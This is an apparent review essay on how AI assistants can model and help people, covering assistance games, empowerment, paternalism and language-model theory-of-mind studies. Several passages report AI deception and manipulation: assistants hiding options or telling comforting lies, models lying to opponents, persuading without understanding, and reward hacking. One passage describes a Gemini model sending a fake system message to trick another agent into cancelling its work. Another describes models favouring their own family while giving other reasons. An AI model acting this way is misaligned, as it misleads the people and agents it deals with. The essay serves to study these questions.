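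To teach a robot her preferences, a person may need to act differently than she would alone. In one published example, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. If she did the same with the robot watching, it would conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00, but a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50. This choice gives up 0.02 on her own items, but the robot's items are worth 4.1 more to her.

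Early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house in the block-building game Minecraft. A standard learning method failed at this task. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any, even when it could have helped.

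In the method that worked, a neural network predicts the player's moves and the rewards, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With this assistant, a simulated player finished 80 per cent of the house using 158 building actions, compared with 71 per cent and 200 actions without it. Real players also needed fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one extra block, it removed the others itself.

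This is impressive, but mistakes in Minecraft are easy to fix. An assistant can act on a guess and wait for a correction because a misplaced block loses only one point and somebody can remove it, whereas Alice can't undo a panic attack.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human's preferences change from round to round and the assistant sees only the human's actions. Even ten possible preferences and five actions for each player give 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. The paper's algorithms guarantee that the two players' average reward will eventually come close to at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The paper also proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption about computationally hard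 problems is false.

The guarantee assumes that the assistant's earlier actions don't change the human's preferences. But they might change Alice's, because one terrible ride taken on the assistant's advice could make her more afraid of buses.

### Helping someone who is mistaken

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that both players see the whole state of the world. Alice would then know that the second bus is empty, so there would be no false belief to correct. When people can be mistaken, a helper has to infer goals from actions more carefully, since someone pulling at an empty box may want the toy that used to be in it.

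In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) tested whether infants take a person's false belief into account when helping him. A man puts a toy in one of two boxes. An assistant then moves it to the other box, either while he watches or while he is out of the room, and locks both boxes out of his sight. The man tries to open the first box, now empty, but can't. The child knows how the lock works and can help.

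When the man had seen the toy being moved, he presumably wanted the empty box open for some other reason, and 18-month-olds more often went to that box. When he had been away, he was probably looking for the toy, and they more often went to the box that held it. The results for 16-month-olds were similar but less clear.

It's doubtful that this shows an understanding of false belief. *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures* (Buttelmann, 2017) describes the psychologist Allen's objection that the children were responding to the social situation and not to the man's mental state. *Actions do not speak louder than words*, a later replication study, calls the original results "at least partially replicable" but notes that the task may measure an understanding of goals. A child could also succeed by registering only that the man doesn't know where the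 toy is, the factive shortcut that Quillien and Taylor-Davies described.

The clearer replication failures concern a different method, which measures where infants look. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) tested 160 two-year-olds and found no evidence that they anticipated an agent's action at all. Two of the original researchers took part. The result weakens the case for early belief-tracking in general, but it doesn't refute the helping study.

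If toddlers do help without representing false beliefs, a simple model of what somebody wants and has missed may be enough for a bounded agent to give a lot of everyday help.

### When a helper hides information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that both players see everything. It identifies three reasons why an assistant that completely shares a person's goals might still show her less than it could.

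An assistant may be able to hide options to convey information that it has no other way to communicate. Suppose Alice has to pick a version of a program from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions will work on her machine. If it can't speak but can hide entries, its best policy is to hide the ones that won't work. If Alice knows that it does this, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. A travel app could likewise leave full buses off her timetable. But if she didn't know about the policy, she might form the false belief that an omitted bus no longer runs.

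An assistant may also want to find out what someone prefers. If Alice only ever sees crowded buses, her choices don't show whether she would take a quiet tram. The assistant could display a quiet tram that doesn't exist and see whether she picks it.

The last reason is that people make mistakes, and more often when the options look close. In one example, a person chooses between two settings, the better worth either 1 or 7 and the worse worth 0. A person who reads a long manual learns exactly how much better the better setting is, while one who reads a short summary learns only which is better and so expects a gain of 4. Emmons and colleagues use the same choice rule as Baker's models, in which people usually but not always pick the better option. At β = 1, the reader of the summary earns 3.93 on average and the reader of the manual earns 3.86, because the manual's reader picks the worse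 setting more often when the gain is only 1. The difference is small, but it supports the familiar idea that telling a frightened friend "this bus is fine" can help more than showing them a table of passenger counts.

Talking removes the first two reasons. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both sides can communicate freely, there is always a best policy in which the assistant hides nothing, provided the person also chooses well. They add that real communication takes time and effort, and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other. Still, the assistant can usually ask Alice whether she would like a tram.

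### Planning feelings and telling comforting lies

Lying to Alice about a bus is more serious than hiding one from her, but it can be very effective. If the assistant persuades her that the chance of a crowd is only 10 per cent, an appraisal model predicts that her fear will disappear, whether or not the claim is true.

Chen, Houlihan and colleagues (2024), in *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind*, turned such a model into a planner. They took the game-show model that Houlihan and colleagues had built to predict emotions, ran it on every available change to the game, and chose among the changes with this rule:

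P(intervention) ∝ exp(β × predicted strength of the target emotion)

In the first experiment, 300 people chose how to make a player feel more of a given emotion. They could change that player's choice (split or steal), change the opponent's choice, or leave both alone. In the second, 250 people designed a whole game to produce a given emotion. The table shows how well three models' probabilities matched people's decisions about the players' choices.

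| Model | Changing one choice | Designing a game |
|---|---|---|
| Full emotion model | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Money only | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Ignores which emotion is wanted | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Nobody had trained the emotion model for planning, so this is good evidence that a model built to predict feelings can also guide attempts to change them. It matched people's choices less well on the size of the pot, which people almost always made large while the model was often indifferent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a less structured model, with no explicit beliefs or desires, could in theory produce the same results. No player in either experiment was actually cheered up or upset.

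The planner treats all 20 target emotions, which included joy, relief, guilt, fury and devastation, in the same way. Someone else has to decide that Alice should feel relieved rather than devastated, and by what means. A planner instructed to minimise her fear at breakfast would tell her "the bus will be empty" every morning, whether or not it was true.

This policy does badly when the ride counts as well as the breakfast. Alice would board a full bus on 15 mornings in 100, so the comforting message is worth 2.5, the same as any unchecked recommendation. The policy would also stop working once Alice noticed that the message never changed. Emmons and colleagues show that a person who knows an assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities even if the assistant hides things from her. Alice would then learn nothing from the message, and the assistant could no longer help her by reporting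 what it had really seen.

A lie is harder to reject when no later choice depends on it. Suppose a woman with dementia asks every evening when her husband, who died years ago, is coming home. The truth makes her grieve again, and she forgets it by morning. If only her feelings count, lying is clearly better. An assistance game gives a different answer if θ includes a wish not to be deceived, but the game can't establish whether she has that wish. A good carer might have asked her earlier in the illness, or might now say "tell me about him", which comforts her without a lie. A planner that can only choose between "truth" and "lie" would consider neither of these options.

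### Keeping options open

A helper that is unsure what someone wants can try to make more things possible for her. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, says how much a person's actions can influence what happens next:

empowerment = maximum of I(actions; later state)

As before, I is mutual information. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach. Someone who can reach four states has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach only one has none.

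In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) rewarded assistants for raising a person's empowerment. In one of their illustrations, an assistant can choose which of four doors to open without knowing where the person is going. It opens only B and C, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

They compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid, where a person was trapped by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The table shows the trials in which the person started at the centre, with a block on every side.

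| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference is faster if the assistant's list of possible goals is short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes puts a block on top of the true goal. The person then stands next to the block and waits, which gives the assistant no new evidence, so both stay stuck. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment, by keeping their options open, avoids this trap but takes a slower route. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which seems right. The assistant could infer the person's goal while it has good evidence and switch to maximising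 empowerment when the person stops making progress.

However, people don't always want more options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that maximising empowerment can conflict with a person's goal when pursuing it limits their other goals. Someone who is trying to stop smoking may ask a friend to hide her cigarettes, and a helper that maximised her empowerment would give them back. The measure also doesn't account for how options feel. It would count the packed first bus as a good option for Alice unless its inputs included the fact that she can't bring herself to board.

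Helping one person can also leave others worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to a 5-by-5 grid of walls and movable boxes and trained assistants to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left it with less influence over its own future than an assistant acting at random did. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which this happened, out of 100 layouts for each type of assistant.

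| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant's objective included harming the bystander, but some stopped on its goal or narrowed a passage. The goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it moved near the user, probably because its movements got in the way. An empowerment maximiser had less reason to freeze the bystander because it already modelled it as moving at random.

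The comparison with a random assistant probably inflates some of these figures. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moves the box that traps it. A random assistant sometimes frees the bystander by accident, so the trained assistant's inaction counts as disempowerment. But freezing someone is clearly harmful whatever the baseline.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving the user's and the bystander's empowerment equal weight. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward, but that reduction may be justified. For example, if Alice's assistant kept the second bus quiet by reserving all its empty seats, Alice would have a more pleasant ride, but Ben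 would have to walk.

### Deciding for someone

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. The assistant would be paternalistic if it locked Alice's door whenever the bus was full and, more subtly, if it decided she was too fragile to hear anything about buses.

The worked example gives a practical argument against this. Suppose the camera is broken, and Alice knows whether the harm from an attack would be 40 or 100, but the assistant doesn't. Recommending the bus is worth −2 and keeping quiet is worth 0. If the assistant tells her that the bus is empty 85 per cent of the time, and she believes it, she will board if the harm is 40 and walk if it is 100. Telling her is worth 1.25, the most of the three options, because the decision then uses both her knowledge of her fear and the assistant's knowledge of the bus.

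The argument weakens when a person's choice doesn't reflect what she knows or values, for example because she is panicking. It also doesn't cover people who object to interference even when it benefits them. Graves and Compson want AI in healthcare to allow for patients' different values and priorities, so that algorithmic paternalism doesn't replace that of doctors. They also report an argument that robotic care could be bad even for elderly people who prefer it, because it would deprive them of respect and human company. They agree that *purely* robotic care would be dystopian, but they expect some to be inevitable and want it to be compassionate.

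An agent must also decide how much to do for someone. Du and colleagues imagine a person in a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her through, or it could clear the way so she can walk. Clearing the way leaves her in charge, though someone who can't walk may prefer to be carried.

Relieving Alice's fear today may make it harder to relieve next year. Therapists often treat agoraphobia by having people gradually face the situations they fear, and an assistant that steered her around every crowd could help maintain her fear. It could just as easily harm her by deciding on its own to send her onto a half-full bus as therapy. It should ask her whether she wants to work on the fear, and with whose help, then plan for the goal she chooses.

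### Whether shared feeling is a good guide

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks people should rely less on shared feeling when they decide whom to help. His book *Against Empathy* (2016) compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up one person at a time and tends to fall on those who are nearby, attractive or similar to oneself. Empathy is also a poor guide when the number of victims matters, since nobody feels a thousand times worse about a thousand victims than about one. Bloom recommends "rational compassion", which combines concern for others with a cool assessment of what would help.

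In a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues, participants read about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. Those who had tried to imagine her feelings were much more willing to move her up the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim.

*Empathy and Compassion* (2014), by Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki, reviews evidence that people can feel concern for others without sharing their distress. In the training studies it describes, participants watched videos of people suffering. Training in sharing the sufferers' feelings made participants feel worse. Training in compassion, in which they practiced wishing others well, then reduced the bad feelings and increased good ones, and it involved a different network of brain regions. This fits Bloom's view well. But in the main comparison the same women did both kinds of training, always in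 that order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Feeling better while watching a video also doesn't show that someone would give better help.

Bloom's critics reply that people partly control whom they empathize with. In experiments by Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011), people felt less for a group of victims than for a single one only when they expected to be asked for money. They may have been suppressing their feelings to avoid the cost. If so, the remedy could be to make people more willing to feel rather than to make them feel less.

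The Sheri Summers experiment also doesn't quite support Bloom's argument for compassion over empathy. Batson was studying empathic concern, which is much closer to the compassion Bloom recommends than to shared distress. Concern for one child seems enough to produce the unfairness. Comparing her with the other children on the list corrects it.

An artificial helper can make that comparison easily, because it can add up the expected effects on a thousand people as readily as on one. But it can be biased without feeling anything. The assistants that froze bystanders had no feelings to focus their attention on one person, but their designers had told them to count only that person.

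### How widely a bounded agent can care

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents become more intelligent as they care about more. The paper defines stress as the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the ability to identify and seek such relief. On this view, one can compare any two agents by the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar around it. A dog cares about much more, but probably not about something 100 miles away and two months from now. Humans can care about what happens after their deaths.

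Compassion grows when an agent treats other beings' stress as something to reduce, much as Yoshida and Man's coupled agent did with its partner's hunger. The limiting case is the Bodhisattva vow of Mahāyāna Buddhism, a commitment to seek complete understanding to help every sentient being throughout space and time. Doctor and colleagues draw the vow as an unlimited sphere of care around a small cone representing what the agent can physically affect. They argue that the vow also drives intelligence, because an agent that wants to help everyone has endless problems to solve.

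An agent can be concerned with many beings without being kind to them. "Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" considers Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture who wants to prevent every being's awakening, and suggests that his goal demands less intelligence than helping them all awaken because he only has to keep things as they are. This is unconvincing because beings who are trying to awaken keep finding new ways to do it, and Māra would have to understand every one of those ways to stop them all.

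The vow also does not by itself enlarge the small cone. Suppose the assistant can check one bus a minute in the hour before work. It can make 60 checks whether it cares about 60 commuters or 1,000, but caring about all 1,000 can change who gets them. Someone like Alice loses 40 points if her bus is full, while someone like Ben loses 5. If the chance of a full bus is 15 per cent, a check saves Alice an average of 6 points and Ben 0.75. If there are 60 people like Alice among the 1,000, giving them the checks saves an average of 360 points in total, compared with 45 for 60 people like Ben.

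So caring about more people can do a lot of good even when the helper's means stay fixed, provided it can find those who need help most. Getting to know all 1,000 commuters as well as it knows Alice would take the helper far longer than an hour. It could instead send each of them a short message asking whether a full bus would be worse than a nuisance, and use its 60 checks on those who say yes.

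## What large language models represent about other minds

A large language model could write that message to the 1,000 commuters, read the replies and pick out the people who most need a check. It would do this without a planner, a table of hypotheses or any other part built to hold what Alice believes. Developers train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and then to follow instructions. If it contains a model of Alice's mind, that model formed during training, and researchers have to look for it.

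A language model could pass a false-belief test by completing a familiar plot, because stories like the one about Sally and her marble are common in the training text. Correct answers alone therefore don't show that the model represents what others believe.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Researchers therefore began to study the numbers a model computes as it reads. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict from these numbers whether a belief was true from a given character's point of view. When they used the classifiers to guide changes to the numbers, the models' scores on theory-of-mind questions changed dramatically.

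So these models contain an internal signal that correlates with characters' false beliefs and affects the models' answers. But the signal may not be specific to beliefs, because a signal for any outdated information would look the same in a story like Sally's.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested language models on stories about beliefs and on two matched tasks that involve no minds. In one story, a woman sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives off before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane, so she would look for it on Elm Avenue. In another version, she watches the move and would go to Juniper Lane. The photograph task replaces her with a picture of the truck, taken before or after it moves. The third task uses a few lines of Python. `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps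 its old values when the original changes, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

The researchers then examined the model's attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. To find out what a head contributes, they saved its output on one prompt and inserted it while the model was processing another.

Suppose that in one story a truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without a woman seeing it, and in a second story it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. In both stories she believes the truck is on Elm Avenue, so that is the right answer. If an attention head signals that her information is out of date, inserting its output from the first story into the second should push the model towards Juniper Lane, even though that is wrong for both stories. A head that only carried the words "Elm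 Avenue" wouldn't have this effect. Sahin and colleagues used pairs of stories in which only the streets are swapped to find the heads that retrieve the answer.

The "divergence" heads, which signal outdated information, and the answer heads were mostly different attention heads. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 1,920 heads in 48 layers, the divergence heads were mainly in layers 29 to 35 and the answer heads in layers 36 to 46. The two patterns of effects had a correlation of only 0.21. When both the woman's knowledge and the answer changed, the sum of the two patterns matched the new pattern at 0.98. A second open model, Gemma-2-27B-it, gave similar results.

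The next table shows how closely the effects of all 1,920 heads in one task matched their effects in another, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Tasks compared | When the information becomes outdated | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photographs and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

In the middle column, the belief task is closer to the Python task than the photograph task is. If the model used separate machinery for minds, the belief task should stand apart from the other two.

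Similar patterns could still hide different signals, so Sahin and colleagues also tried moving the signal between tasks. They measured how the output of 22 divergence heads differs, on average, between outdated and up-to-date prompts, and added this difference while the model answered a new question. The size of the resulting shift towards the other answer, as a percentage of the shift from the task's own signal, was:

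| Question about | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Reversing the signal reversed its effect on beliefs, and shuffling it among the heads nearly eliminated that effect. A signal taken from photographs of food trucks can change a model's answer about where a woman will go. But the transfer is uneven, so the tasks probably share only part of a mechanism.

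The signal seems to direct the answer heads to the right place in the text. When the woman's belief was false, those heads normally drew on the old street. After the researchers removed the average difference between false and true beliefs from the model's activity, the heads drew more on the new street. Adding the difference to true-belief stories made them draw more on the old street.

### Whether the signal is an explicit representation

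Studies of the human brain have usually found that the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Many researchers think this region is part of a system for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in the two language models, but they warn that belief-specific computation may exist alongside the shared mechanism they found. They looked for what the tasks have in common, and all of them have the same simple structure.

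The mechanism resembles the computation-saving shortcuts that Quillien and Taylor-Davies, and Butterfill and Apperly, described for bounded agents. Tagging Sally as "ignorant" wasn't enough for an observer that kept no record of the old location. A similar tag can be enough for a language model, because its input contains the whole story and it can retrieve the old location from the text when asked.

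The divergence signal only partly counts as an explicit representation of someone's belief. Researchers can separate it from the answer and alter it, but it represents outdated photographs as readily as outdated beliefs, and the experiments don't show that the model can inspect it. It's also unclear how the model connects the signal with a particular person. If Alice thinks the second bus is full and Ben thinks it is empty, an assistant has to track who believes which. The experiments asked about only one person's belief at a time, and Sahin and colleagues leave this problem to later work.

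Alice's case is harder in other ways. She believes that the bus is *always* full, which may never have been true, so her belief may not preserve any earlier fact. Her fear isn't a record of anything that could go out of date. Sahin and colleagues also didn't test beliefs about beliefs, or characters who learn several things in turn. They caution against assuming that the mechanism handles more varied plots, because GPT-4o was right only 9 per cent of the time on stories that another team generated to trip models up.

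### Writing beliefs down

A model can also represent another agent's belief explicitly by writing it down. If an assistant writes "Alice thinks the second bus is full" before it answers, the sentence serves the same purpose as the logical formula B(Alice, full). The assistant can read the sentence, reason from it and correct it.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can list the relevant facts in a story and what every character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Each model read 895 short stories, and the researchers compared its lists with reference lists that averaged about 25 statements per story. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of the model's statements that are right with the share of the reference statements that it found. For example, if 12 of a model's 18 statements were right and they covered 12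 of 20 reference statements, its F1 would be 0.63.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the nine models in this part, at 0.62. Models were better at listing facts than at assigning them to characters. When Bawatneh and colleagues supplied the statements and asked the models to label them, the models had particular trouble saying whether information was private, shared or public. Accuracy on this label ranged from 56 to 75 per cent.

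Models with better lists didn't always answer questions better. Gemma-3 27B had the second-best lists but came last of nine on ordinary questions about the same stories, getting 54 per cent right. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was absent. An assistant could likewise predict correctly that Alice will walk today, but wrongly record that she knows the second bus is empty, and so conclude that there is no point in telling her.

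The absolute scores depend a lot on the scoring method. The study used another language model, GPT-5, to identify matching statements. Replacing it with Llama-3.3 raised the scores by 14 to 19 points, though GPT-5 agreed with human judges more often. A language model also wrote the reference lists, after researchers checked its work on 21 stories. Models lose accuracy when they have to work out who knows what, and this finding is more reliable than the absolute scores. All ten models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

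### Knowing when to tell someone something

Answering questions about Alice's beliefs is only useful to her if the assistant also takes those beliefs into account when it acts. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, built a game that tests whether models do this. Characters in a room see objects go into bags and boxes, and some leave before the objects are moved. The model being tested can then tell somebody something, ask for information, or pass. Telling and asking each use up half a point. Finally, one character has to name what is in a container, and a right answer earns that character's team a point.

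If the model's teammate has a false belief, telling them the truth earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points and passing earns 0. If the teammate already knows the truth, telling still earns 0.5 but passing earns 1. Always telling and always passing both lead to mistakes, so the model has to track what the teammate believes.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act immediately, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Newer models matched a small group of human players at tracking what others knew. Their accuracy fell when a teammate's knowledge changed more often, but adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect, which suggests that they were tracking knowledge.

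When the models had to act immediately, none did notably better than chance at recognising that they themselves might lack information. The best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks when they could write out their reasoning first. This improvement is good for Alice, because an assistant has to recognise that it hasn't checked the bus today before it will check.

Writing also helped models withhold information. Without it, they tended to tell whoever was about to answer what was in the container, even if that person already knew or was on the other team. A considerate assistant likewise has to avoid telling people things they already know, such as telling Alice every morning that there is a second bus.

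The models that could reason in writing also lied to opponents more often and more effectively. They used the same understanding to inform teammates and deceive opponents, much as the children in Wimmer and Perner's experiment did when they predicted what the character would say.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

Ackerman's players have three kinds of move and receive a description of every event. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more difficult task. Two or more agents, each run by a language model, move around a simulated house. They can enter only certain rooms and send only a few messages, and they know different things. For example, one agent may know which cabinet a bowl belongs in, while only another can reach it. After each run, the researchers also asked the agents what their partners knew.

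The table shows the average share of successful runs and the share in which the model correctly answered the questions about its partners. The researchers emphasized situations that models had already failed more heavily when generating the hard tasks.

| Model | Standard: task done | Standard: questions right | Hard: task done | Hard: questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
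| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

No model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts. The agents often had the information they needed but didn't use it in time. In one run, an agent revealed the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object in the wrong one. In another, an agent used a message on a partner it couldn't reach. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to such problems in handling who knew what. They also checked that agents could complete every task when nobody had any secrets, so the tasks were physically possible.

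However, the hard tasks probably exaggerate the gap between stating and acting, because the program that wrote them learned mainly from tasks that models had failed to complete, and the questions were not made harder in the same way. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models acted better than they reported, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The scores for the last three models in the table are also somewhat too low, because some of their runs never finished and were counted as failures.

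A different experiment found no clear gap in the best model it tested. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), a model has to make characters believe certain things by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, it can give a character a false belief about where a clock is by letting him see the clock in the lobby, sending him out and then moving it. Slater and colleagues gave 600 such tasks to six models and divided the same tasks among 40 people.

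GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, although its performance varied more with the setting. It did about as well at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at the questions. Every model was better at producing true beliefs than false ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because hiding things from people is harder than letting them look. The characters also did only what the model directed, whereas a real person won't simply go where an assistant wants them and may wonder why it wants them there.

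The gap between how well language models understand others and how well they act on that understanding depends on the model and the task. It seems to be largest when several agents have to share information with few messages. These results therefore don't support a general claim that language models understand others but can't act on it. None of the tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, so even the scores of zero on the hard household tasks may be out of date.

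### Persuading people without knowing what they think

A model can also persuade someone without working out what that person thinks. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, with human persuaders in a game about policy proposals.

The persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as how fast AI develops and how much the public trusts it, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four. Revealing two specific facts would persuade the target, but revealing all of them would lead it to choose a different proposal. The persuader therefore does best by finding out what the target knows and wants before choosing what to say.

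The persuader can see the target's knowledge and values in the "revealed" version but has to ask about them in the "hidden" version. At first, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only if the facts justified it. In later experiments, the targets were people, who either acted on assigned values or judged by their own. The table shows how often persuaders succeeded.

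| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, hidden | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask questions. It asked fewer than the human persuaders did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed more than twice as many facts. With human targets, its success no longer depended on asking. In the hidden games with assigned values, it asked a question in fewer than half of games on average, yet won about half of all these games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program would have accepted only 2 per cent of the same pitches.

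Part of the explanation is that people are cooperative. They volunteered what they wanted, and they sometimes chose the persuader's proposal when it was no worse for them. In 19 per cent of the games with assigned values, they made a better choice than the program would have, so they weren't simply being fooled. When people judged by their own values, o3 could also try to change what they cared about.

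The study gives good reason not to treat persuasiveness as a sign of understanding. An assistant might persuade Alice to take a bus by confidently listing facts about timetables and seats, without ever finding out that crowds frighten her. But o3's failure against the program could have causes other than a poor model of minds. Moore and colleagues mention weak planning, limited memory and an unusually unhelpful partner. The 94 per cent figure comes from only 18 games, and the study tested no newer models.

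### Emotions inside a model

Researchers have also found representations of emotion inside language models. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) cites a finding by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) that these representations can affect misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

These representations therefore do more than help the model choose emotional words, but the result is about the model's behavior, not its understanding of another's feelings. A helper has to represent another's feelings without letting them impair its own behavior. If representing Alice's panic made an assistant plan worse, it would be less useful to her just when she needed it. Training a model to treat itself and others alike, as Carauleanu and colleagues proposed, could make this harder. A more useful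 finding for a helper would be that changing only the model's representation of Alice's fear changes what it does for her.

### How models treat other models

Cassel and colleagues mainly study whether language models act as if other models' welfare mattered. They define welfare regard as a tendency to take another's good or harm into account for the other's own sake, which is close to empathic concern. It's uncertain whether language models have any welfare, but a helper can show concern for a recipient either way.

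Researchers tested five models (Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in seven settings. In one, a model manages another that receives insulting comments on its code. In a second, two models share a computer queue, and one can get its work done only if the other gives up places. In a third, a model sees messages from a peer struggling with a mathematical proof. In a fourth, a model is asked to design an experiment that might be bad for the model it studies, for example by giving it an impossible task.

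Claude showed apparent regard most often, in 38 per cent of cases on average, while the other models ranged from 27 to 32 per cent. The models also differed widely in how they helped. Claude was the most likely to comfort the insulted subordinate, Grok was the most willing to give up places in the queue, and Gemini most often offered practical help with the proof. In experiments with impossible tasks, Claude, without being asked, gave the subject a way to leave 29 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Gemini.

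The researchers then tested what Claude's help depended on. They told it to review conversations in which one agent was being harsh to another, and varied how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened. The number made a difference in three of the six conversations. In those three, Claude always intervened when fewer than three others would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. Intervening takes review away from other conversations and not from Claude, so the choice is more like dividing a limited resource among others than like giving something up.

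In another test, Claude could finish its own task or abandon it to help a peer. The peer's message came in five versions, from calm to extremely distressed. Claude kept working when the distress was moderate or absent, and almost always helped when it was high.

Both results fit an agent with a fixed other-regarding weight λ, since greater distress suggests a larger benefit from helping, and more neglected conversations mean a larger loss. However, an agent can write a distressed message without being distressed, just as a stranger can pretend to panic to get Alice's taxi. Models sometimes try to trick each other. When a Kimi model wouldn't give up its places in the queue, a Gemini model sent it a fake system message with instructions to cancel its work. The models that received such messages generally recognised the trick.

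A fixed λ can't easily explain the effect of the recipient's name. Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, and Grok treated other Groks worse. To separate the name from the behaviour, Cassel and colleagues switched the labels in a setting where Claude could share resources. Claude shared with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude 51 per cent of the time, but with Claude labelled as GPT-5.5 only 15 per cent of the time. It rated both as about equally capable, so it doesn't seem to have expected a Claude to make better use of the resources. It rarely mentioned the name when explaining its choices, and usually said that sharing was efficient or that refusing let it focus on its task.

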